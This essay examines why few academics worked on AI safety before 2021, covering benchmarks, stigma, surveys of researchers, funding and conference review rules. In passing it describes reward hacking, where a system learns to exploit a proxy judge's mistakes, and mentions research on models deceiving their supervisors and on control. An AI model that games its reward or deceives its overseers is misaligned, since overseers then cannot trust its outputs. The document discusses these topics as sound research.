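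Scalable oversight remained a small field before 2021, and its best-known proposals came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind. In one, published in 2018 by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems debate a question before a judge who could not answer it alone. Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that needs even less computing than CIFAR-10. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, was 59.4 per cent accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when two systems took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The experiment was inexpensive and had a clear score and a baseline that another group could have tried to beat, but it didn't become a benchmark. Perhaps academics saw that reading digits from a few pixels was very different from judging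 work that people can't check, or perhaps the question didn't interest them yet.

Research on reward hacking also stayed small, even though the Gridworlds included a toy score for it. A more realistic test, which Hendrycks described in his 2023 talk, emerged around 2022. The researcher takes a large model trained on human judgements and treats its judgements as correct. The large model's judgements on pairs of answers are used to train a smaller, less accurate model, called the proxy. A third system learns to please the proxy, and the researcher tracks the scores it gets from both models. In a hypothetical run, the proxy's score might rise from 1 to 5 while the larger model's score rises to 3 and then falls to 2. The scores diverge when the system begins to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Because the process is automatic, different groups can compare remedies. Interest in language models was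 already rising when Hendrycks's group was building its benchmark on ideas like this, so any later growth in papers would be hard to credit to the benchmark alone.

In the same talk, Hendrycks said alignment was much less developed than robustness or monitoring. He estimated that there were about ten papers on honesty, which concerns whether a model's outputs match what it internally represents as true.

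### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases. The sizes are rough judgements based on the counts and ratings above, and they include researchers outside universities.

| Problem | Score before 2021 | Size of the research area by about 2021 | Other attractions or obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Yes, with a public challenge in 2017 and RobustBench in 2020 | Very large (over 3,000 preprints from 2018 to mid-2021) | Striking images, security, cheap experiments, clean mathematics |
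| Calibration | Yes | Large (perhaps three times out-of-distribution detection) | Cheap; useful in many applications |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Yes, with a baseline from 2016 | Medium | Cheap; no attacker |
| Robustness to blur, weather and similar changes | Yes, with a standard test from 2019 | Medium and growing | Practical; no attacker |
| Safe exploration | Yes, in the Gridworlds (2017) and Safety Gym (2019) | Medium, mostly in constrained reinforcement learning | Smaller field; Safety Gym arrived late |
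| Side effects | Yes, in the Gridworlds and SafeLife (2019) | Small | Smaller field; SafeLife arrived late |
| Reward hacking | Only in toy worlds | Small | Memorable examples; little agreement on definitions |
| Scalable oversight | None agreed | Small, and mostly in companies | Right answers hard to obtain |
| Hidden functions | None agreed | Medium | Security; cheap |
| Interpretability | None agreed | Large | Funding, demand from users, appealing pictures |

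A benchmark was neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety problem to attract many researchers. Interpretability and hidden functions both attracted many without one, while side effects had a score from 2017 and stayed small. Benchmarks may still have helped. Academics who already cared about side effects used SafeLife within a year, and the 2016 baseline gave later work on out-of-distribution detection a result to improve on. We can't tell from the table how much benchmarks helped. All four areas with a firm score outside the toy worlds and simulated robots reached at least medium size, but so did two of the three problems with no agreed score, and the problems with scores were also easier to define.

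Adversarial robustness accounts for most of the apparent success of benchmarks, but it had several other advantages. One was that people could see the problem at a glance, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives ease of illustration as a reason for concentrating on images. A striking demonstration can't have been enough by itself, though, because reward hacking remained a small research area even though its example of a burning boat that circled for points was just as memorable.

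Low cost doesn't distinguish the cases well either. Any university could afford experiments on CIFAR-10, but it could also afford the Gridworlds experiments and the debate experiment on handwritten digits.

The mathematics probably mattered more. Limiting the size of the change defines the attacker's problem exactly, and theorists could prove that no change below a certain size would alter a particular model's answer. Researchers could therefore publish proofs as well as scores, and a proof, unlike a score, does not depend on which attack they tried. Side effects had no equally settled definition, because a designer has to decide which changes to the world count as harm, and reasonable people may disagree.

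Computer security had an established community with its own conferences and its own reasons to care about adversarial examples. Its researchers had studied how to evade spam and malware filters before Szegedy's team looked at neural networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* singles out malware detection because errors there directly affect security, and Akhtar and colleagues add driver assistance in cars and face recognition in cash machines and phones to the systems at risk. Security research also rewards successful attacks, which researchers can demonstrate without ranking them against every earlier one. That fits the lead that attack papers gained around 2016. Work on hidden functions had the same connection to security and grew without a settled benchmark. Robustness to snow and blur had no such connection and drew less attention than adversarial robustness.

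## Other explanations for the small number of academics

Interpretability attracted academics even though it had no agreed score, while research on side effects had one and attracted few, so something besides benchmarks influenced what academics worked on. Researchers who lived through those years say that many colleagues mocked talk of dangerous AI or thought the danger too remote to matter. They also say that the systems of the time seldom failed in ways relevant to safety, that money was short, and that the people most worried about AI did much of their work outside universities.

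### An unserious subject

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of machines much cleverer than people. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, had recently entered machine learning and already worried that AI could cause human extinction. He recalls that AI researchers often dismissed the book as philosophy. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, had begun to give similar warnings in 2013, but people around Krueger dismissed him as part of an older school of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known deep learning researchers, also played down the danger at first. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

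By 2016 the tone was more polite. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared that year, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on some other topic. He felt they were treating him like a cult member. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, makes a similar comparison in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. She likens academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

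Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were still toxic words in machine learning, and that people often derided discussions of superintelligence as science fiction. They traced this partly to the "AI winters", periods when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. Companies had become somewhat more tolerant of such talk than universities. They also thought safety researchers were to blame, because they complained a lot and produced few good papers. Hendrycks and Woodside's account rests mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience.

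Ridicule could have practical consequences for doctoral students, who need a supervisor's support and later a reference. Krueger remembers professors telling students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time, even after language models had begun to improve. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

The stigma attached mainly to talk of superintelligence and extinction, and a researcher could study side effects in a simulated world without mentioning either. Amodei and colleagues had shown how in 2016. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that safety was becoming more acceptable because people associated it with robustness and reliability, which they already respected. Stigma is therefore a better explanation for why few academics wrote about extinction than for why few worked on side effects. The main witnesses to the stigma also wanted others to take the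 subject seriously, so they may remember being rebuffed more clearly than being ignored.

### What researchers believed

Academics may have thought the danger unlikely or distant. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people expected machines to overtake humans within decades while others ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the longest series of later polls, with four surveys since 2016 of authors from leading machine learning venues.

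Respondents to these surveys estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity, such as extinction.

| Year of answers | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
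|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 220 on each of several questions | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The dates and the 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 10 per cent is for a slightly different question, about the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to that question in 2023 was also 5 per cent. The first two surveys covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two added four more venues.

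Fewer researchers dismissed the danger than the small number of safety papers suggests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reports that 48 per cent of respondents to the 2016 survey wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less. By 2023 the share wanting more had reached 70 per cent, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). However, the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include interpretability and public policy, so respondents could want more of it without worrying about extinction.

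A better candidate explanation is that advanced AI seemed far off. In 2016 the typical forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, when a doctoral student of 25 would be 70. A student could accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster and still leave the problem to a later generation. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 follow-up survey reworded many questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other surveys. But its median date for human-level AI was 2060, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports, so three surveys in six years gave almost the same date.

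Between mid-2022 and October 2023, the expected date of powerful AI came forward by more than a decade, while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent. This shift in timing came around when ChatGPT appeared, just before the number of safety papers jumped. So if a change of belief brought academics into the field, it was probably about when powerful AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be.

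Respondents to the 2023 survey were also asked about the alignment problem in Russell's formulation, in which an advanced system does exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems. They may have thought it premature, too hard or unrewarding for their own careers, but their answers don't show which.

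Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2047, but they did not expect machines to be able to perform every occupation until 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities forecast 34 years, while those given probabilities and asked for years forecast 17. *Thousands of AI Authors* also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. A stated 5 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers believe when they choose a project.

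Low response rates may have skewed the results too. About 15 per cent of the people contacted answered in 2023, and 10 per cent in 2024. The 2023 invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid disproportionately attracting worried researchers, and the organisers looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to matter much.

More recent polls show considerable concern. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10 per cent or more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they judged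 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. It counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction.

Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. The samples and questions differ too much for these results to show a trend.

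### Ninety-seven interviews

Survey answers don't show why some researchers don't work on problems they consider important. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates asked about this in interviews with 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Their median age was about 30, and about two-thirds worked only in universities. ChatGPT had not been released yet, so the interviews record opinion shortly before safety research began to grow quickly.

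Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that very general, highly capable AI would arrive eventually. Of these 73 people, 32 per cent gave a date within 50 years, 40 per cent said between 50 and 200 years, and 18 per cent said later than that. Some gave more than one answer. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Fifty-five people accepted it at some point, and 40 never did. Objectors said that testing would catch such faults, that ordinary progress would solve the problem, or that designers would avoid dangerous objectives.

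Many of the participants were new to the subject. Seventy-six per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people who accepted the argument, 30 had not heard of alignment. So some academics stayed out of the field because nobody had told them about it, a simpler reason than stigma, disbelief or career pressure. When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

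Gates asked some of the participants whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others had their own priorities and skills, felt too far from the forefront of the research, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. The answers of the 13 give some support to the view that academics lacked well-defined problems, although they asked for research questions rather than benchmarks.

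The share of interested people in the whole group is probably lower than the reported 24 per cent, because Gates tended not to ask participants about their interest if they had rejected the arguments. One person, who knew what the study was about, sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

### Few failures to look at

Before about 2020, researchers had few examples of safety problems in current systems to study. Amodei and colleagues gave this as a reason for the neglect of side effects and reward hacking in 2016, and Krueger's account of how the neglect ended is consistent with it. He had long been surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the new and basic questions that scientists usually enjoy. He thinks they became interested because language models made the problem practical. GPT-3 had abilities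 that only skilled users could bring out, so getting a model to do what it was able to do became a technical problem with commercial value. Within a few years researchers accepted alignment as a central problem, though many still didn't think misalignment threatened human survival.

A researcher in 2015 could also have had a sensible reason to wait before working on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that new methods in machine learning periodically make older ones useless, as BERT did to most earlier techniques in language processing. They found it hard to imagine a safety technique from the late 2000s that would still apply in 2022, though datasets might have lasted, as would a community of trained people.

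Some failures were visible early, though. The discovery that image classifiers were easy to fool led to thousands of papers, which fits this explanation, but the burning boat did not draw a comparable number of academics to reward hacking. Perhaps failures attract academics mainly when they occur in systems that people use or sell, and the boat was in a video game, where it harmed nobody. The effect of visible failures is also hard to separate from the effect of access to large models, which few academics had at first.

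### Money

A shortage of grants could have kept safety research small even if professors and students wanted to do it. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and that most organisations in the field rely on donors worried about advanced AI, many of them connected to the effective altruism movement.

The sums are poorly documented. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the increase in funding to the years after 2014, when *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning brought new money and people into the field, but they give no yearly totals. The clearest figure comes from Coefficient Giving, a large donor formerly called Open Philanthropy (and the main funder of Transformer itself), which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working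 on what it calls transformative AI. At about $500,000 for an American doctorate, that would pay for 410 doctoral students if all of it went to doctorates, but universities received only part of it. The rest went to non-profits and individual researchers. Without comparable figures for universities before and after 2021, nobody can say how much of the growth was a response to funding.

Interpretability, which had generous DARPA funding and a large community, is the best evidence that money matters. But funders also follow researchers' interests, and DARPA may have backed the subject because interest was already rising. Private funding for safety grew after 2014, yet safety research, narrowly defined, was still tiny in 2020. Much of the new money went to new institutes outside universities, and companies paid for their own research, so it didn't necessarily reach professors. A lack of grants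 can't explain why professors who already had students and a few GPUs seldom tried the AI Safety Gridworlds.

### A field outside universities

The modern study of alignment began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, but much of the discussion took place in online communities. Researchers later published technical results on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Authors join the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify.

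Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to. Speed also matters to them, since someone who expects human-level AI within a few years may not want to spend months on a paper and its reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere.

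Forum posts don't count as lead-author papers, so a student who worked mainly in this community would have had little to show a hiring committee. Reviewers would have found few peer-reviewed papers on the subject to compare a submission with. The forums also put some academics off. Krueger has written that LessWrong members endorsed unproven claims about AI so confidently that some established researchers thought the members greatly overestimated their own knowledge. More recently, language-processing researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

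There were links between the safety community and academia, however, such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. The safety community was also so small that the field would have stayed tiny even if all of it had moved into universities. Separation can explain much only if it kept other academics from hearing about the problems, as Gates's interviews suggest it may have.

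### What each explanation predicts

All these explanations are consistent with the field being small in 2020, so its size then doesn't show which is right. They differ more in what they predict about its later growth.

| Explanation | When growth should begin | Which problems should grow first | Who should join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication incentives | At different times, as each problem gets a score | Those with scores and baselines | Students and supervisors from areas with similar benchmarks |
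| Stigma | After respected researchers speak out | Those that sound respectable, then extinction and loss of control | People who had worried in private |
| Disbelief | When forecasts of powerful AI come closer | Those that matter most in very capable systems | Researchers who have changed their minds |
| No visible failures | When widely used systems misbehave | Those that appear in current models | People who already study those models |
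| Money | A year or two after new grants | Those that funders favour | Supervisors with grants, and their students |
| Separate communities | When forum authors submit to conferences, or academics start to read the forums | The forums' own topics | Existing safety researchers and their contacts |

The pattern of research before 2020 is evidence against a simple version of the stigma explanation. Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a newspaper article about the danger in April 2014, Bostrom's book followed, and by the end of 2016 AI safety had a well-known paper, a conference workshop and a centre at Berkeley. Broadly defined safety research grew from 2016, but work on highly capable systems hardly did. This could still fit the stigma explanation, because the respectable problems grew first, as expected from the table. But publication incentives could also explain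 it, since robustness was both respectable and easy to score.

Krueger remembers interest in practical alignment work surging from about 2020, when GPT-3 came out, but the share of accepted papers on safety barely moved in 2021 and 2022. GPT-3 may have changed what some researchers wanted to work on without yet giving them much to publish.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Researchers had already submitted some of the papers accepted in 2023, so ChatGPT can't have caused all of that year's rise in safety papers. It is a much more plausible cause of the larger jump in 2024.

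At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known public statement of that year, a sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed it, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Krueger, who initiated the statement, says that professors had begun to approach him with serious worries in 2021 and 2022, although researchers still tended to raise the subject cautiously and watch for a reaction. The statement may have made it easier to speak openly, but it can't have started the growth in papers, because most of the papers accepted in 2023 were submitted before it appeared.

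The topics of the new papers separate the explanations more clearly. Most dealt with interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, and hardly any with scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biorisk. If researchers had joined because they now expected dangerous machines soon, or because they could finally admit that they worried about extinction, more of them would probably have worked on those last four topics. Agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI pursued, hardly grew, so the new researchers did not simply adopt the forums' agenda. Red-teaming and alignment training deal with faults that anyone can find in a chatbot, and their results are numerical, so we would expect them to be popular if either visible failures or publication incentives had drawn researchers in.

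Interpretability is a more ambiguous case, because it was an established academic subject as well as a forum topic and a favourite of some funders. Hendrycks has attributed the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund, and that some language-processing professors had taken up the subject as a result. This is consistent with both the money explanation and the prediction that newcomers would come from groups already studying language models.

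Nobody has counted where the newcomers came from, so the last column of the table is the hardest to check. Krueger says that most researchers who turned to alignment with the rise of language models did not engage seriously with the risk of extinction. If he is right, few of them had privately worried about that risk but stayed away because of stigma. Transformer reports a roughly 20-fold rise over three years in applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Applicants may have been drawn by the research, the jobs or concern about the danger, so the rise alone doesn't favour any explanation.

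Several things changed at around the same time after 2022, and their effects mostly can't be separated. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, anyone could see a capable model misbehave, forecasters expected powerful AI more than a decade sooner than before, Meta had released models that universities could run, and talk of extinction had become more respectable. Any one of these changes could have produced the jump in 2024 papers by itself. Publication incentives changed little that year, but they may still have kept the field small before then.

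### Causes that multiply

A constant obstacle can keep a field small without affecting when it grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an academic takes up a safety problem only after meeting five conditions. The academic must have heard of the problem (40 per cent have), think it serious and timely (50 per cent of those), be willing to risk colleagues' disapproval (50 per cent), find money (30 per cent) and expect a publishable paper (30 per cent). The share who meet all five is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 per cent.

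Now suppose that a famous chatbot raises the first three figures to 90, 80 and 90 per cent and leaves those for money and publishing unchanged. The share rises to 5.8 per cent, and an observer would be right to credit the chatbot. But if twice as many academics had expected a publishable paper from the start, the original share would have been 1.8 per cent instead of 0.9. Growth in the share shows which obstacles shrank, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the remaining ones are.

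The hurdles also reinforced one another. Stigma gave worried researchers a reason to gather on forums, and the resulting shortage of peer-reviewed papers made the subject look less serious to other academics. Because there were few failures to study, it was hard to build a convincing test, and the lack of a test gave students less reason to start working on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside suspect that incentives also shape beliefs. Researchers who improve AI's general abilities have a motive to think the risks are small, since otherwise they would face guilt or a difficult change of subject. Researchers without large computing budgets have a motive to think that scale matters little and that powerful AI is therefore far away.

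The number of professors changes slowly, so any early shortage lasts a long time. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would probably have been many more professors in 2022 able to take on students who wanted to study it. Krueger remembers students whose professors told them that alignment was a waste of time. With more safety professors, those students would have had other possible supervisors.

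## Changes to review rules and what they have altered

Conferences can change their review rules every year, while universities need a decade or more to train and appoint new safety professors. Since 2020 the main conferences have given reviewers new instructions, opened separate tracks for work that is hard to present in a results table, and begun to judge different kinds of paper by different criteria. Organisers often publish how many papers a change attracted, but they have rarely measured whether it affected what researchers choose to study.

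### Instructions about the state of the art

ICLR tells its reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper, since the paper can still offer new and useful knowledge. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to avoid objecting that a result falls short of the best score. It reasons that a best score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and that a method may be valuable because it is more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret.

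These instructions rule out a bad reason for rejection, but they don't make it easier to judge a paper on an unmeasured problem, such as the hypothetical paper on reward hacking.

Reviewers also often ignored the scoring instructions AAAI gave them in 2013, which were meant to favour exciting but imperfect papers. Such an instruction could change which paper scores higher. Suppose a reviewer rates one paper 9 for originality and 4 for execution, and another 6 and 7. If the two qualities count equally, both papers get 6.5. If originality counts double, the first gets 7.3 and the second 6.3. A reviewer who chooses an overall score by general impression and fills in the rest afterwards would cancel the instruction without noticing.

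Nobody seems to have compared reviews from before and after the ICLR or ACL instructions. The 2022 language-processing reviews that Purkayastha and colleagues studied seldom criticised a paper for falling short of the best score, which is the objection the instructions forbid. That could mean the instruction worked, or that reviewers never cared about the best score as much as authors believed. A conference could test this by giving the instruction to a random half of its reviewers.

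NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which area chairs write a first summary of the reviews before authors reply. An area chair could use the summary to tell authors that a request for another baseline won't determine whether their paper is accepted. Authors had five days in late July to respond, which is long enough to run one more baseline but not to build a test for a problem that has none.

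### Separate tracks

In 2020 EMNLP began publishing a companion volume called Findings, for papers that reviewers judged sound but the main conference had no room for. Authors get a reviewed publication without spending months on another round of submissions, though it carries less prestige.

A second chance of this kind should help slow projects most. Suppose that, in the invented four-year plan, Findings adds ten percentage points to each paper's chance of acceptance at every submission. The chance of getting at least two papers accepted then rises from 98 to nearly 100 per cent for the student working on benchmarked problems, and from 33 to 62 per cent for the one working on unmeasured problems. The real effect is probably smaller, because hiring committees may not count a Findings paper as a full one.

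NeurIPS set up its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often didn't fit among papers about new algorithms. Reviewers on this track could hardly reject a paper for contributing only a dataset, a practice Rogers and Augenstein had complained about in 2020. AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) and SafeLife (2019) came out before the track existed, so they would have had to compete with papers about methods for a place at NeurIPS.

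Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track grew from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024, when it accepted 25.3 per cent, or about 460. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), growth slowed in 2025, and the organisers took further steps to hold the track to the main track's standards. Building a test therefore became about as likely to lead to a NeurIPS paper as proposing a method. The growth alone doesn't show that the track drew people to neglected problems, because language models greatly increased demand for new tests in the same years.

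In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets. It told reviewers that a benchmark paper can be original in the design of its task or in what it reveals about existing benchmarks, and that "Beating a baseline is not required." The same applies to a paper that proposes a new way of scoring. Reviewers instead ask whether the benchmark fills a real gap, whether it allows reliable comparisons between methods, and whether another team could rerun it from the description. Anyone submitting reusable software must supply working code.

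A dataset alone is no longer enough for NeurIPS, which expects authors to explain which claims their data can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. For example, a student might submit a simulated house in which an agent loses points for breaking things. The student could claim that a low breakage score shows the agent avoids the kinds of damage in the simulation, but admit that it shows nothing about other kinds. This rule suits early tests of safety problems, which are usually simplified, because authors can state the simplifications openly. NeurIPS also welcomes reinforcement learning environments, so the simulated house would be in scope.

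The track rewards researchers for building a test, but the test does little for work on a problem until other groups use it. No one has published a count of how many of the track's benchmarks were taken up by another group, or how many addressed a problem that had no benchmark before.

#### Tracks for arguments

ICML and NeurIPS also have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction instead of reporting a new method. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have been a natural candidate for such a track in 2016. In 2025, the first year of its track, NeurIPS received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 remained, and it accepted 40 of these, or about 8 per cent, a third of the main track's rate.

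In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined the 191 position papers from 2025 whose text and reviews were public. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to sort the papers by main claim. About 75 per cent proposed adjusting an existing practice, for instance by replacing a worn-out benchmark. Only 17 per cent proposed a new direction. One of their examples of a new direction is the claim that machine learning safety should be a mainstream research agenda. A person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's answers chose the same category for 81 per cent of them.

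Reviewers rated adjustments and new directions almost equally, at 6.24 and 6.29 out of 10. The shortage of new directions therefore seems to arise mainly when authors decide what to write. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers can check from an experiment whether a benchmark is flawed, but can only guess whether the field should move towards a new problem. They also suggest that hiring committees may dismiss papers proposing new directions as speculation. The audit did not test these explanations. It also missed most rejected papers, because conferences don't publish submissions that authors withdraw. It covered 55 of the about 456 papers that NeurIPS rejected after full consideration, so it can't rule out that reviewers were harsher on new directions in the missing papers.

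Yang and colleagues also looked at a hand-picked list of earlier papers that changed what the field worked on. Most of them gave other researchers something to build on or test, such as a benchmark or a set of proposed experiments. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which was on the list, proposed experiments for each of its five problems. Arguing that a problem matters may therefore have little effect until somebody also shows how to start on it. Yang and colleagues want conferences to ask authors which kind of claim they are making, and to invite papers that pair a new direction with something others can use.

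#### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a conference track for papers that refute or criticise earlier ones. Journal editors can retract or correct a paper, but most machine learning conferences have no such process. The proposal's examples include an award-winning ICML 2022 paper, which claimed that a way of condensing training data protects privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive one, and that one of the paper's proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival, but did not publish the finding because the field would not value it. A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

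A track for refutations would reward researchers for finding errors in published results. That would have helped in adversarial robustness, where Carlini and others broke one published defence after another. It would do less for research on side effects or oversight, where there are few published results to refute.

NeurIPS has since done part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which they had described as respected but little known, was an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces 16 accepted papers. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a broader remit, because researchers can sometimes reproduce a result exactly even though the conclusions drawn from it are misleading.

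### Five kinds of paper at NeurIPS

In 2026, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types and told reviewers to apply the usual criteria differently to each.

| Type | Main contribution | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any; most papers belong here | Sound work that other people are likely to use or build on |
| Theory | Proofs and mathematical analysis | Correct proofs and reasonable assumptions; experiments are optional |
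| Use-Inspired | A method or framing for a specific practical need | A need that already exists outside the NeurIPS community |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too large to validate in one paper | Strong support for every claim, and the potential to change how researchers work |
| Negative Results | An explanation of why something fails | A surprising failure that matters, with an analysis of its causes |

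NeurIPS warns that the bar for significance and originality is high for the last two types. Neither authors nor reviewers can change a paper's type after submission.

Suppose the student has written a paper on side effects that proposes a new definition of unnecessary damage and tests it in the simulated house. As a General paper, it would formally qualify for credit for originality, since the guidelines count new problem framings and new metrics as original. But reviewers are also asked whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. A reviewer is free to stress that question, so the paper could meet the same objections as before.

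The Theory type would suit the student better if the definition led to a proof, perhaps that any penalty of a certain form also stops the agent from doing useful work. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to mark a theory paper down for lacking experiments, and it counts a good new definition as a contribution in itself. The 2022 definition of hackable rewards is an example. Scalable oversight would be harder to fit into this type, because much of the difficulty lies in how people judge long pieces of work, which is hard to state as a theorem.

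The paper would probably fail as Use-Inspired work, because reviewers are told to reject needs that researchers have made up to present an interesting method, and the student built the house to illustrate the problem. A hospital whose delivery robots knock things over would have a real need. Problems that researchers expect only in future systems, such as models skilfully deceiving their supervisors, do not yet give any user such a need.

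The Concept & Feasibility category fits the paper best, since a definition and one small demonstration cannot settle how to prevent side effects in general. But NeurIPS still wants strong support for whatever the paper claims, and sends partly supported ideas to workshops. Reviewers must also believe that the idea could change how people solve an important class of problems, and they tend to disagree about how important a new idea is. In the invented calculation of review scores, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 would cut the chance of acceptance for a divisive paper with an expected score of 6.3 from 62 to 24 per cent. A student with a sensible but modest idea might do better to submit it under General.

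A Negative Results paper has to contradict a widely held belief. The guidelines' example of a result that doesn't qualify is a proof that a linear classifier can't separate classes whose boundary is curved, which is correct and important but surprises nobody. This type of paper therefore suits subjects in which researchers have already adopted a method. Adebayo's demonstration that some saliency maps hardly changed when he randomised the network's weights would have qualified, as would the finding that published defences against adversarial examples didn't work.

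Few people hold firm beliefs about how to prevent side effects, so the student has less to overturn. One belief they might challenge is that ordinary progress will solve such problems, as some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 thought. To do so, the student would need to show that agents go on causing damage as they become more capable, and explain why. NeurIPS doesn't require a remedy, which is a real concession to people who study problems nobody can yet solve.

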